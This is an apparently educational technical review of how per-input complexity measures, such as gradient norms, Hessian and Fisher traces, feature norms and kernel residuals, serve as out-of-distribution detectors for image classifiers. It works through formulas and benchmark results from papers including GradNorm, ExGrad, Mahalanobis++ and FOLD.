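# Function-space complexity measures as signals of anomalous or out-of-distribution inputs

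## What does it mean to measure a network's complexity at a single input?

A per-input complexity measure is a number, computed from a trained neural network at one input, that describes how the network's function behaves around that input. This behavior can vary between inputs. For example, the same change to a few pixels may barely affect the output for one photograph but change the predicted class for another. Researchers have proposed using these measures to flag anomalous or out-of-distribution inputs, reasoning that training shapes the function near the training data and leaves its behavior elsewhere less certain.

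A warning is needed because most machine learning assumes that test data follow the same distribution as training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that deployed models receive all kinds of inputs and can assign misleading confidence to unfamiliar ones. For example, an animal classifier given a picture of a lorry still has to divide its probability among the animals. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Most complexity measures serve as post-hoc detectors, which work on a trained network without retraining it.

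### The classifier and its derivatives

A classifier f(x; w) has input x and weights w. All the layers before the last together turn x into a list of activations, the feature vector h. The last layer is linear and computes the logits z = Wh + b, one number per class, where W and b are part of w. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the largest of these is the model's confidence. Training adjusts w to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

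Almost all the measures use derivatives of this function. The input Jacobian, J_x = ∂z/∂x, has one row per class and one column per pixel, and shows how sensitive each output is to each pixel. The parameter Jacobian, J_w = ∂z/∂w, is taken at the same input but has one column per weight, and shows how sensitive the outputs at x are to each weight.

Second derivatives describe curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and large values mean that the loss curves sharply. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write it as a sum over data points, so a single term of the sum is already a per-input quantity. For a softmax classifier the chain rule splits that term in two:

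H(x) = J_wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J_w + Σ_i (p_i − y_i) ∇²_w z_i

Here y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The part before the plus sign equals the Fisher information F(x), a matrix that measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the weights change slightly. New inputs have no label, so computing the Hessian requires a stand-in such as the predicted class, while the Fisher information depends only on the model's own probabilities. Both matrices have one row and one column per weight, which makes them far too large to store, so detectors reduce them to a single number such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal) or the largest eigenvalue.

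### From the whole function to one input

Learning theorists first measured the complexity of networks to explain generalisation, or why a model that fits its training data also does well on new data from the same source. Classical measures describe the entire set of functions that an architecture could represent. The best known, the VC dimension, has an upper bound of order P·L·log P for a piecewise linear network with P weights and L layers, as Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021) recount in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*. Larger networks do not generalise worse in practice, although this bound suggests they should. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 2,160 networks to perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The network that did best on new images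 had around 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one able to fit the data.

Researchers therefore turned to the one function that training had found. One way to measure its complexity is with a function-space norm, which assigns a single size to the whole function. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) derives this norm exactly for ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For networks with one input, one hidden layer and no limit on the number of units, the smallest weight norm that can produce a function f is the larger of ∫|f″(x)|dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. The integral measures how much the function bends in total, so penalizing large weights during training in effect penalizes bending.

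Average sensitivity is another option. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the geometric complexity of a network over a data set D as

(1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} ‖J_x(x)‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. One can also count linear pieces. A ReLU network cuts its input space into regions and computes a single linear function on each, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, treat the local density of these regions as a proxy for how complex the function is in that neighbourhood.

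Removing the average from a network-wide measure often gives a per-input one. Without its sum, the formula of Dherin and colleagues gives ‖J_x(x)‖² for each input x. In a ReLU network, this value is constant within each linear piece. Removing the average works less well for the bending integral, because its integrand, |f″(x)|, is zero inside every piece of a ReLU network and infinite at the joins. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, deal with a similar difficulty by adding small random noise to the network's bias terms and computing the expected amount of region boundary per unit volume around x. This gives a smooth density at each input, which they average over the data to measure the complexity of the whole network.

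Other global quantities are not averages at all, and for these the natural per-input version is the amount that one input adds. Kernel methods give the cleanest case. A kernel K(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between inputs, and among all functions in its space that pass exactly through the training points there is one, call it g, with the smallest norm. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, give the formulas from which its squared norm follows: yᵀK⁻¹y, where y now lists the training targets and K holds the similarities between training inputs. Add one more point x with target t, and standard block inversion shows that the squared norm grows by

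(t − g(x))² / r(x), with r(x) = K(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

where k lists the similarities between x and the training inputs. The numerator is the error that g makes on the new point. The denominator r(x) is the part of x that the training inputs do not cover. A detector has no target t to work with, so r(x) is the piece it can use.

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the same reasoning to probabilities. They object that the older norm-based measures don't depend on the test sample and so are useless for OOD detection. They add the test input to the training set with each possible label in turn, refit the model each time, and record the probability that the refitted model gives to the added label. The regret is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. With two classes, if the training data strongly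 favor one label, the two refits might give 0.97 and 0.05, which sum to 1.02, so the regret is 0.02. If the model can easily fit either label, they might give 0.95 and 0.90, so the regret is 0.62. Refitting a deep network for every label of every input would be very slow, so Bibas and colleagues derive a closed formula for the last layer alone.

### Four families of measure

The simplest measures are norms, such as the norm of the feature vector, ‖h(x)‖, or of the loss gradient, ‖J_wᵀ(p − y)‖. The gradient norm is proportional to how far one step of gradient descent on the input would move the weights. The detector GradNorm uses a gradient norm of this kind.

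Curvature measures summarise the Hessian or the Fisher information at x. The trace of the Fisher information is tr F(x) = Σ_i p_i ‖∇_w log p_i‖², which is the average squared gradient norm over the labels the model could predict, weighted by their predicted probabilities, so curvature and gradient size are closely related.

Sensitivity measures describe how much the output changes when the input changes, rather than the weights. If each pixel receives independent noise of small variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J_x(x)‖², where J_x is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the input. The Jacobian describes only the linear piece on which x lies. A companion measure is the distance from x to the edge of that piece. According to Hanin and Rolnick, this distance equals the smallest value, over all neurons, of |s(x)| / ‖∇s(x)‖, where s is the neuron's input including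 its bias.

Kernel measures compare x with the training data using a similarity function derived from the network. The usual choice is the tangent kernel, the inner product of two parameter Jacobians, K(x, x′) = ⟨J_w(x), J_w(x′)⟩. When K(x, x′) is large, a small weight change that moves the output at x′ tends to move the output at x too. With this kernel, r(x) above gives the part of the input's effect that no training example covers.

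These families of measures overlap. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ in the middle of the Fisher information depends only on the predicted probabilities. With two classes, its entries have size p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Curvature can therefore differ by a factor of 25 between two inputs with identical Jacobians. Differentiating the softmax probabilities instead of the logits, as Novak and colleagues do, introduces the same matrix. A measure with an elaborate derivation may therefore be the model's confidence, or the size of its features, in another form, so a fair test has to compare it with those two numbers directly.

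### What counts as an anomaly

Salehi and colleagues trace interest in the subject to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". They add that the definition doesn't specify the space in which to measure deviation, since an input can look ordinary in raw pixels but lie far from the rest in a network's internal representation. For a neural network, one might want to detect at least three things, which a classifier of animal photographs can illustrate.

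The lorry is an example of distribution shift, in which an input comes from outside the training distribution. In most image benchmarks, this means the input shows a class of object absent from training. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division into near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR, near-OOD inputs show objects similar to those in the training data, while far-OOD inputs show things such as digits, textures or scenery.

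A deceptive input is one designed to make the model err. An adversarial example might be a photograph of a dog, with pixel changes too slight to notice, that the model labels a cat. A backdoor is behaviour planted in the model beforehand that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square. Neither an adversarial example nor an input containing a trigger needs to look unusual to a person.

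The remaining target is an unusual internal mechanism. Suppose the model correctly labels an ordinary image of a dog, but because of a photographer's watermark in the corner rather than the dog. This is a mechanistic anomaly, and a detector that compares only images or outputs may miss it. Success on one of these targets is weak evidence about the others, because a measure that reacts to new object classes may not react to a watermark.

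### Judging a detector

A detector assigns each input a score, and somebody must choose a threshold beyond which to reject. Take ten inputs, five ID and five OOD, with a score meant to be higher for anomalies:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD |

AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input above a random ID input. Here, the OOD input scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs. In the other two, the ID input with score 7 ranks above the OOD inputs with scores 5 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

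FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, the threshold must accept all five, which puts it just above 7. Two of the five OOD inputs then pass, so FPR95 is 40%. A single high-scoring ID input can raise FPR95 a lot while barely changing the other metric, which is why papers usually report both. A threshold of 4.5 would catch every anomaly in the table but reject one of the five normal inputs.

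Using a complexity score to flag anomalies requires choosing a threshold. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) list several options, including a quantile of the scores on training data and a value tuned on known OOD examples. Tuning assumes we know what the anomalies will look like. The rarity of anomalies also matters. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises about fifty false alarms for each real anomaly, however good the AUROC.

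### Complex pictures and complex functions

AUROC can also fall far below 0.5, which means that the score separates normal from anomalous inputs but ranks them in the wrong order. Serrà and colleagues trained generative models, networks that assign a probability to whole images, on CIFAR-10. The models assigned higher probabilities to out-of-distribution photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set than to CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC was 0.083.

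They propose that the cause is the complexity of the image. They estimated complexity by the size of the image file after lossless compression, and found that its correlation with the model's log-probability was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. Images of one constant colour received the highest probabilities. When they simplified random noise by averaging it over larger and larger blocks, its probability rose step by step. Subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-probability raised the AUROC on SVHN to 0.950 for Glow, one of the two models they tested. Reversing the original score would also have helped on SVHN, but it would have ruined the result on pure noise, which the original score separated perfectly.

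The complexity of a network's function at an image depends on the network, unlike the image's compressed size. Two networks can give quite different values at the same photograph. Dherin and colleagues observe that the Jacobian of a linear function f(x) = Ax + b is A at every input. A blank square and a field of static therefore receive the same value under such a function, however differently they compress. The two kinds of complexity may still be correlated in a particular benchmark, and where the OOD images are much plainer than the training images, a compression baseline is a simple way to check what a detector is responding to.

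### Why theory does not fix the direction

Complexity is worth measuring at individual inputs because training constrains a network's function only near the training data. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin(x), which looks far more complicated than the function x but is almost exactly zero between −0.01 and 0.01. Dherin and colleagues note that a network's average sensitivity over the training set can be low even when its function is unsmooth in regions without training data. Novak and colleagues also found that networks were less sensitive near training points than away from them, which suggests, but does not establish, that anomalous inputs will show high complexity.

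A function need not vary wildly where no training data constrain it. In the one-dimensional setting of Savarese and colleagues, one of the fits with the smallest norm is a piecewise linear function that bends only at training points and continues straight beyond the outermost ones. A measure of this function's bending would be positive at some of the training points and zero at every unfamiliar input.

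High confidence can also lower the measured curvature. Park and colleagues note that as the feature vector grows, the logits grow, the softmax saturates and the curvature they compute in feature space shrinks towards zero. An unfamiliar input with large features could then look flatter than a familiar one. Novak and colleagues saw something similar at individual test points. The highest Jacobian norms belonged mostly to misclassified images, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

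Even the regret, which Bibas and colleagues designed around the test input, can be low where there is no training data. They fitted a single-layer network to two classes from the Iris data set of flower measurements and mapped the regret across the plane. The regret was high in two corners without training data. It was low in the other two, which were just as empty, because they lay far from the decision boundary and one added example would hardly have changed the prediction there. A detector that rejects only high regret would accept a flower from either low-regret corner, although the training data contained none like it.

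## Do the sizes of features and gradients separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones?

The size of a loss gradient is one of the simplest complexity measures, but researchers have disagreed about which inputs should have larger gradients. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected larger gradients for unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expected larger gradients for familiar inputs and based their detector, GradNorm, on this. Both teams reported strong results, but they used different losses. The algebra of the last layer shows how much the choice of loss matters.

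### Gradients as the amount a model would have to change

Lee and AlRegib treat the size of the gradient as a measure of how much the model would have to change to fit an example. A well-trained model should need little change to fit inputs like its training data. New inputs have no label, so Lee and AlRegib use one that matches no single class, which they call a confounding label. In their example, a classifier of dogs and horses has to fit the label "car". The network already computes features that describe a photograph of a dog, so it only has to connect them to the new label. It would also have to learn new features to fit an unfamiliar image, so the gradient should be larger.

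In Lee and AlRegib's experiments, the artificial label marks every class as present at once. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately as present or absent. For each set of weights in the network, they sum the squared entries of the gradient, so every input yields a list of numbers. In a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, these numbers were clearly smaller for MNIST images than for images from four other data sets. They then trained a small second network to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs using these lists. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 on the house numbers of SVHN, compared with 0.883 for the model's confidence. On TinyImageNet, a set of small everyday photographs, it reached 0.932, while a detector based on distances between feature vectors reached 0.997.

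These results support the prediction less than they seem to. The second network trained on images from the OOD data set it later had to detect, which is rarely possible in deployment. It could also learn to treat either larger or smaller gradients as a sign of unfamiliar inputs, so a high AUROC doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs had larger gradients. Huang and colleagues retrained the detector with random noise as its only unfamiliar data and tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its FPR95 was 70.15%, not far below the 76.96% obtained using the model's confidence alone.

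### GradNorm splits into feature size and confidence

In GradNorm, Huang and colleagues compare the prediction with a uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C. Models tend to be more confident on familiar inputs, and a confident prediction is far from uniform. Moving it towards uniform should therefore take a larger change in the weights. GradNorm accepts inputs with large gradients and rejects those with small ones.

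The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Between the uniform distribution u and the prediction p, it is

D(u‖p) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k − log C

Writing p in terms of the logits turns this into

D(u‖p) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − (1/C) Σ_k z_k − log C

The derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1/C. In the last layer, the weight W_kj multiplies the feature h_j and adds the result to z_k, so the chain rule gives

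∂D/∂W_kj = (p_k − 1/C) h_j

GradNorm is the L1 norm of this gradient, meaning the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Every entry is a number that depends only on the class times a number that depends only on the feature, so the sum factorises:

GradNorm(x) = ‖h‖₁ × Σ_k |1/C − p_k|

The first factor is the total size of the features. The second, the output term, is zero for a uniform prediction and approaches 2 for a very confident one when there are many classes. A forward pass produces h and p, so the score requires no gradient computation.

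Three made-up inputs to a three-class network show how this works. The last column gives the gradient norm when the label is the model's predicted class instead of the uniform distribution.

| Input | Feature size | Prediction | Output term | GradNorm | Norm with predicted class as label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, confident | 10 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.13 | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Unfamiliar, undecided | 6 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
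| Unfamiliar, confident | 12 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.13 | 13.6 | 2.4 |

A GradNorm threshold of 5 accepts the familiar input and rejects the undecided one. The third input has the highest score because the model is confident and the features are large, so any threshold that accepts the familiar input also accepts the third.

The last column reverses the order of the first two inputs. With the predicted class as the label, the same derivation gives 2‖h‖₁(1 − p_max), where p_max is the model's confidence, so a confident prediction produces a small gradient. Huang and colleagues observed this reversal on ImageNet. The scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs also overlapped much more than with the uniform target, and on SUN, a data set of scenes, FPR95 was 48.35 percentage points higher. The formulas suggest that the scores overlap more because two effects partly cancel. If familiar inputs have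 larger features and more confident predictions, both raise GradNorm, but with the predicted class as the label, higher confidence lowers the score.

With Lee and AlRegib's label, an unfamiliar input could have a larger or a smaller gradient than a familiar one, depending on its logits and the size of its features. For the last layer, the squared gradient is proportional to ‖h‖₂² Σ_k (1 − σ(z_k))², where ‖h‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the feature vector h and σ turns each logit z_k into a probability between 0 and 1. In a ten-class network, the sum is about 9 if one logit is very high and the other nine are very low, about 10 if all ten are very low, and 2.5 if all ten are zero.

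### The experiments on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a 101-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. The OOD images showed plants and animals (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures (Textures), all from classes absent from ImageNet. GradNorm's average FPR95 was 54.70%, compared with 71.03% for the best competing detector, the energy score log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is a smooth version of the largest logit. This was the best result for a post-hoc detector on this benchmark at the time, but later methods have done better.

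They also tested the two factors separately and took gradients from different parts of the network:

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size alone | 71.00% | 0.747 |
| Output term alone | 73.18% | 0.817 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 54.70% | 0.863 |
| GradNorm, all weights | 69.35% | 0.811 |
| GradNorm, first block of layers | 73.52% | 0.764 |

Neither factor alone does as well as the product, so on this benchmark feature size improves detection beyond what confidence achieves alone. The comparison between layers counts against the idea that a large gradient reveals missing features. Most of a deep network's layers extract features, so their gradients should carry the clearest signal if that idea were right, but including them made the detector worse.

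Changing the softmax temperature T, which divides the logits, tests the factorisation. A very low T makes almost every prediction nearly certain. The output term is then nearly the same for every input, so the ranking depends almost entirely on feature size. At T = 0.0625, FPR95 was 70.95%, almost identical to the 71.00% for feature size alone.

GradNorm's performance also depends heavily on which norm it uses to combine the gradient's entries. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 (Euclidean) norm raised average FPR95 to 76.83%. The L2 norm factorises in the same way, so this choice changes only how the score summarises the features and the probabilities. L1 had the best average, but on Textures an exponent of 0.8 gave an FPR95 of 33.40%, compared with 61.42% for L1. GradNorm also did worse on larger networks. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%.

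### The same information without gradients

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, asked whether the gradient contributes anything to these detectors. They tested networks trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 on the other two data sets, giving six pairs. They compared seven gradient scores, each computed both for the last layer and for all the weights, with two scores that use only the predicted probabilities.

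One of the seven is their own, ExGrad. It draws a label from the model's predicted probabilities and averages the gradient norm over the possible draws. If the label is class k, the derivatives with respect to the logits have absolute values that sum to 2(1 − p_k). Averaging over the classes gives, for the last layer,

ExGrad(x) = 2‖h‖₁ Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

Squaring the norm before averaging gives the trace of the Fisher information, so this variant also measures curvature. The two gradient-free scores are the output terms of ExGrad and GradNorm without the feature size.

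| Score | Average AUROC over six pairs |
|---|---|
| GradNorm, all weights | 0.892 |
| GradNorm, last layer | 0.906 |
| Average squared gradient norm, all weights | 0.921 |
| ExGrad, last layer | 0.925 |
| ExGrad, all weights | 0.926 |
| Output term of ExGrad | 0.933 |
| Output term of GradNorm | 0.935 |

The two gradient-free scores had higher averages than every gradient score. However, their margin over ExGrad is small compared with the variation between pairs (a standard deviation of about 0.06), and some gradient scores did better on particular pairs. The safer conclusion is that computing gradients brought no overall benefit. GradNorm is exactly its output term multiplied by ‖h‖₁, so the table also shows the effect of including feature size. Including it lowered AUROC on five of the six pairs but raised it from 0.948 to 0.995 for the CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN.

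Another of the seven scores shows the risk of reading too much into an AUROC. It averages the gradient of log p_k over the model's own predicted probabilities and then takes the norm. In exact arithmetic, that average is zero for every input, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The score's last-layer version still had an average AUROC of 0.741, presumably because rounding errors varied with confidence and feature size.

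On ImageNet, GradNorm's output term, which measures confidence, had an average AUROC of 0.816. Multiplying it by feature size, which gives GradNorm itself, raised this to 0.864. Igoe and colleagues found that feature size times the energy score did better, averaging 0.879 and beating GradNorm on all four OOD data sets. Replacing the L1 norm of the features with an exponent of 0.3 raised the average to 0.917, but they chose that exponent using the test data, so the figure is optimistic. ExGrad fell to 0.694, perhaps because its output term is small for confident inputs while their features tend to be large. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a version with the output term reversed also got worse when they multiplied it by feature size, falling from 0.799 to 0.748.

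These results refute the claim that GradNorm uses information in the gradients that is absent from the features and outputs. For the last layer, this follows from the algebra alone. The gradients of earlier layers depend on more than h and p, but the experiments show that adding these gradients to the norm rarely helps. However, a norm reduces millions of derivatives to one number and discards the gradient's direction, which might still distinguish two inputs whose gradients are equal in size. Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information that existing methods do not extract.

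They also tried to test Lee and AlRegib's explanation directly. They argue that changing the output for one isolated input requires no new features, because the model's outputs on other inputs can change too. Their score, BatchGrad, therefore adds one training example from each class to the loss. If large gradients indicate a need for new features, using all the weights should work better than using only the last layer, but the average AUROC was 0.787 with all the weights and 0.925 with only the last layer.

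This test is less decisive than the averages suggest. The whole gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the version using all the weights performed at chance on both OOD data sets. On the other two networks, the versions were about equal. The added examples may also have had little effect, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and a well-trained model has gradients close to zero on examples it already fits. The last-layer versions of BatchGrad and ExGrad are therefore almost the same detector, and their AUROCs differ by at most 0.011 on any pair. The results do not support Lee and AlRegib's explanation, but BatchGrad added little to the test that ExGrad already provided.

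### Why familiar inputs often have larger features

GradNorm's gains on ImageNet depend on familiar images having larger feature vectors. Part of the reason lies in how the last layer works. As Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, point out, one can write the logits, leaving out the bias, as

z = ‖h‖₂ (W ĥ)

where ĥ is the feature vector rescaled to length 1. The direction ĥ determines which classes the features match, and the length ‖h‖₂ multiplies all the logits. Suppose a direction gives 0.3 for one class and 0 for two others. At length 5 the logits are 1.5, 0 and 0, and the confidence is 0.69. At length 10 they are 3, 0 and 0, and the confidence is 0.91.

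Training encourages this extra length. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that cross-entropy pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1, which forces feature norms up. Once a training image's features point in the right direction, lengthening them always lowers the loss. Training does not directly lengthen the features of images unlike the training data.

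Another reason is that training adapts the units to patterns in the training images. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues argue in *T2FNorm* (2023) that unfamiliar images lack many of these patterns, so fewer units become active and the norm is smaller. They propose rescaling all feature vectors to a common length during training but measuring the unscaled length at test time. Rescaling at test time as well would amplify an unfamiliar image's weak activations until they resembled those of a familiar one.

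*Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) interprets the norm of a hidden layer as the confidence of a classifier hidden in that layer, which would explain why feature size and confidence often agree. The paper also points out that the ordinary norm ignores how strongly units are deactivated. A ReLU unit outputs zero whether its input is −0.1 or −5, so the norm of its output is the same for both. The paper's negative-aware norm measures both activation and deactivation.

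Feature size is sometimes better measured before the last layer. In a CIFAR-10 network, Yu and colleagues found that OOD images strongly activated the last block of layers, so their feature norms overlapped with those of familiar images. The block before it separated the two much better. To choose a block without using OOD data, they cut each training image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroyed the object but kept the local detail. They then selected the block with the highest average ratio of the original image's norm to the shuffled image's norm.

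Feature size at the chosen block worked well as a detector on some networks. On VGG16, an older architecture trained here on ImageNet, its FPR95 was 27.55%, compared with 53.53% for the energy score. On ResNet50, its FPR95 was 35.45%, slightly worse than the 31.43% for a version of the energy score that clips unusually large activations. Yu and colleagues also kept the direction of the last layer's features but replaced their length with the norm from the chosen block. When the model's confidence was used as the detector, this change lowered FPR95 from 50.63% to 35.56% on one CIFAR-10 network. Feature size at an earlier block can therefore add information that the final prediction lacks.

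Some of that information may concern how plain an image is, which also distorted the generative models of Serrà and colleagues. Yu and colleagues report that SVHN images, which are simpler than CIFAR-10 images, had small norms in every block except the last. Places365 contains scenes about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, and on these feature size did worse than the energy score. GradNorm shows the same pattern, though the two teams used different networks:

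| FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as familiar data | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm, chosen block (Yu and colleagues) | 7.13% | 62.54% |
| Energy score, same network | 30.47% | 43.67% |
| GradNorm (Huang and colleagues) | 17.76% | 57.85% |
| Energy score, same network | 49.80% | 46.48% |

On both networks, the score that includes feature size does much better than the energy score on house numbers but worse on scenes. A good average across such data sets may therefore depend more on how many of them contain plain images than on how well feature size detects new classes.

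### When unfamiliar inputs have the larger features

Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that familiar images do not generally have larger feature norms. They compared norms across a range of ImageNet networks, using OOD photographs from NINCO, a data set cleaned of images that contain ImageNet classes. The NINCO images often had larger norms than the ImageNet images, both in networks trained only on ImageNet and in networks first trained on larger collections. Noise and other synthetic images usually had small norms, consistent with the earlier work. Müller and Hein attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks trained for a very long time.

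Feature size also varies for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Müller and Hein found large differences in feature norm between classes, and between images of the same class, in SwinV2-B, an image network that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. A familiar image from a class with typically small features could score lower than an unfamiliar image that the network places in a class with large features.

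Müller and Hein focus mainly on a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which uses feature size in the opposite direction from GradNorm. This distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, taking into account how much the features normally vary in each direction. A large distance counts as evidence that the input is OOD. In SwinV2-B, inputs with longer feature vectors tended to have larger distances, whether or not they were familiar. Müller and Hein showed the effect by rescaling the features of the NINCO images but not those of the ImageNet images. When they doubled the length of the NINCO feature vectors, the detector rejected every NINCO image. At about half the original length, it accepted all of them, and it still did so when every feature was zero.

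Cook and colleagues describe a related problem with detectors that estimate how common a feature vector is. A perfect photograph of a cat might have unusually large features, which would make it look rare even though it shows a familiar class. GradNorm would easily accept the same photograph. To address this problem, Cook and colleagues and Müller and Hein both rescale every feature vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, rescaling lowered the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis detector from 58.2% to 31.3%. But in a network whose feature norms already varied little, FPR95 rose from 31.3% to 35.7%.

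Using feature size as a detector therefore requires knowing whether unfamiliar inputs produce larger or smaller features than familiar ones in that network, and familiar images alone cannot show this. The shuffled images of Yu and colleagues offer only a partial check, because a network could produce small features for a shuffled photograph but large ones for an intact photograph of an animal it was never trained on.

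## Do unfamiliar inputs sit where the loss curves more sharply?

Some detectors rely on the assumption that the loss is flatter at familiar inputs than at unfamiliar ones. A small change to the weights should barely affect a prediction that training has determined, but it may change one that training never constrained. In 2026 Park and colleagues checked this assumption by measuring the Hessian on familiar and unfamiliar images, then built a detector, FOLD, on a version of the same quantity that takes less compute.

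### Measuring the Hessian

They used networks already trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset. For each network, they estimated the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and the trace is the total curvature over all directions.

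Hutchinson's method estimates the trace without building the whole matrix H. It draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 and computes vᵀHv. Products of two different entries of v average to zero and the square of any entry is 1, so the average of vᵀHv is the sum of H's diagonal entries, which is the trace. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), v = (1, 1) gives 7 and v = (1, −1) gives 3, and their average is the trace, 5. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace* (2022) explains that computing Hv takes only two gradient computations, first the gradient g of the loss and then the gradient of the number g·v, which equals Hv. The software that Park and colleagues used, described in *PyHessian* (2019), finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H until the vector points along the sharpest direction.

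| Network and measure | ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest eigenvalue | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 |
| CIFAR-100, largest eigenvalue | 317 | 682 | 2,348 |
| CIFAR-100, trace | 10,578 | 25,447 | 26,034 |
| ImageNet-1K, largest eigenvalue | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 |
| ImageNet-1K, trace | 26,834 | 46,543 | 61,296 |

Curvature was higher for OOD images in every network. Park and colleagues conclude that it also grows with the severity of the shift, but this increase is clearer for the largest eigenvalue than for the trace. On CIFAR-100, the trace was only 2% higher for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones.

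The two measures can disagree because Park and colleagues averaged the loss over all the images in a data set before taking the Hessian. Averaging first doesn't change the trace, since the trace of an average is the average of the traces. But the largest eigenvalue also depends on how alike the images are. If two images each have a curvature of 10 along one direction only, the Hessian of their average loss has a largest eigenvalue of 10 when the directions coincide and 5 when they are perpendicular.

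For the CIFAR-10 network, the largest eigenvalue was 6,978 on SVHN's house numbers and 1,398 on TinyImageNet, although the trace was only 16% higher on SVHN. House numbers resemble one another more than everyday photographs do, so the directions in which the loss curves sharply probably coincide more often. A detector that sees one image at a time can't rely on the steep rise in the largest eigenvalue. The trace was slightly lower on the scenes of Places365 (far-OOD) than on TinyImageNet (near-OOD).

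Park and colleagues also plotted the trace for individual images. In the CIFAR-10 network, ID values cluster near zero, while OOD values spread towards much larger ones. In the CIFAR-100 network, the values for each OOD data set form two separate humps. In the ImageNet networks, ID images have smaller and less variable traces than OOD images.

They report no AUROC for these traces, and a large gap between averages doesn't guarantee a high AUROC. Suppose every ID image has a trace of 10, and so do 80 of 100 OOD images, while the other 20 have a trace of 500. The OOD average is 108, more than ten times the ID average, but the AUROC is only 0.6. The simpler curvature that FOLD computes gives some idea of the real overlap. With FOLD's basic form on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted 51% of OOD images.

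### The Fisher trace combines feature size and uncertainty

The paper doesn't name the loss whose Hessian it measures. FOLD uses the energy, log Σ_k exp(z_k), which doesn't depend on a label. Cross-entropy is the energy minus the logit of the labelled class, so both losses have the same second derivatives with respect to the logits, diag(p) − ppᵀ. Their Hessians with respect to the weights differ only in the term that contains second derivatives of the logits.

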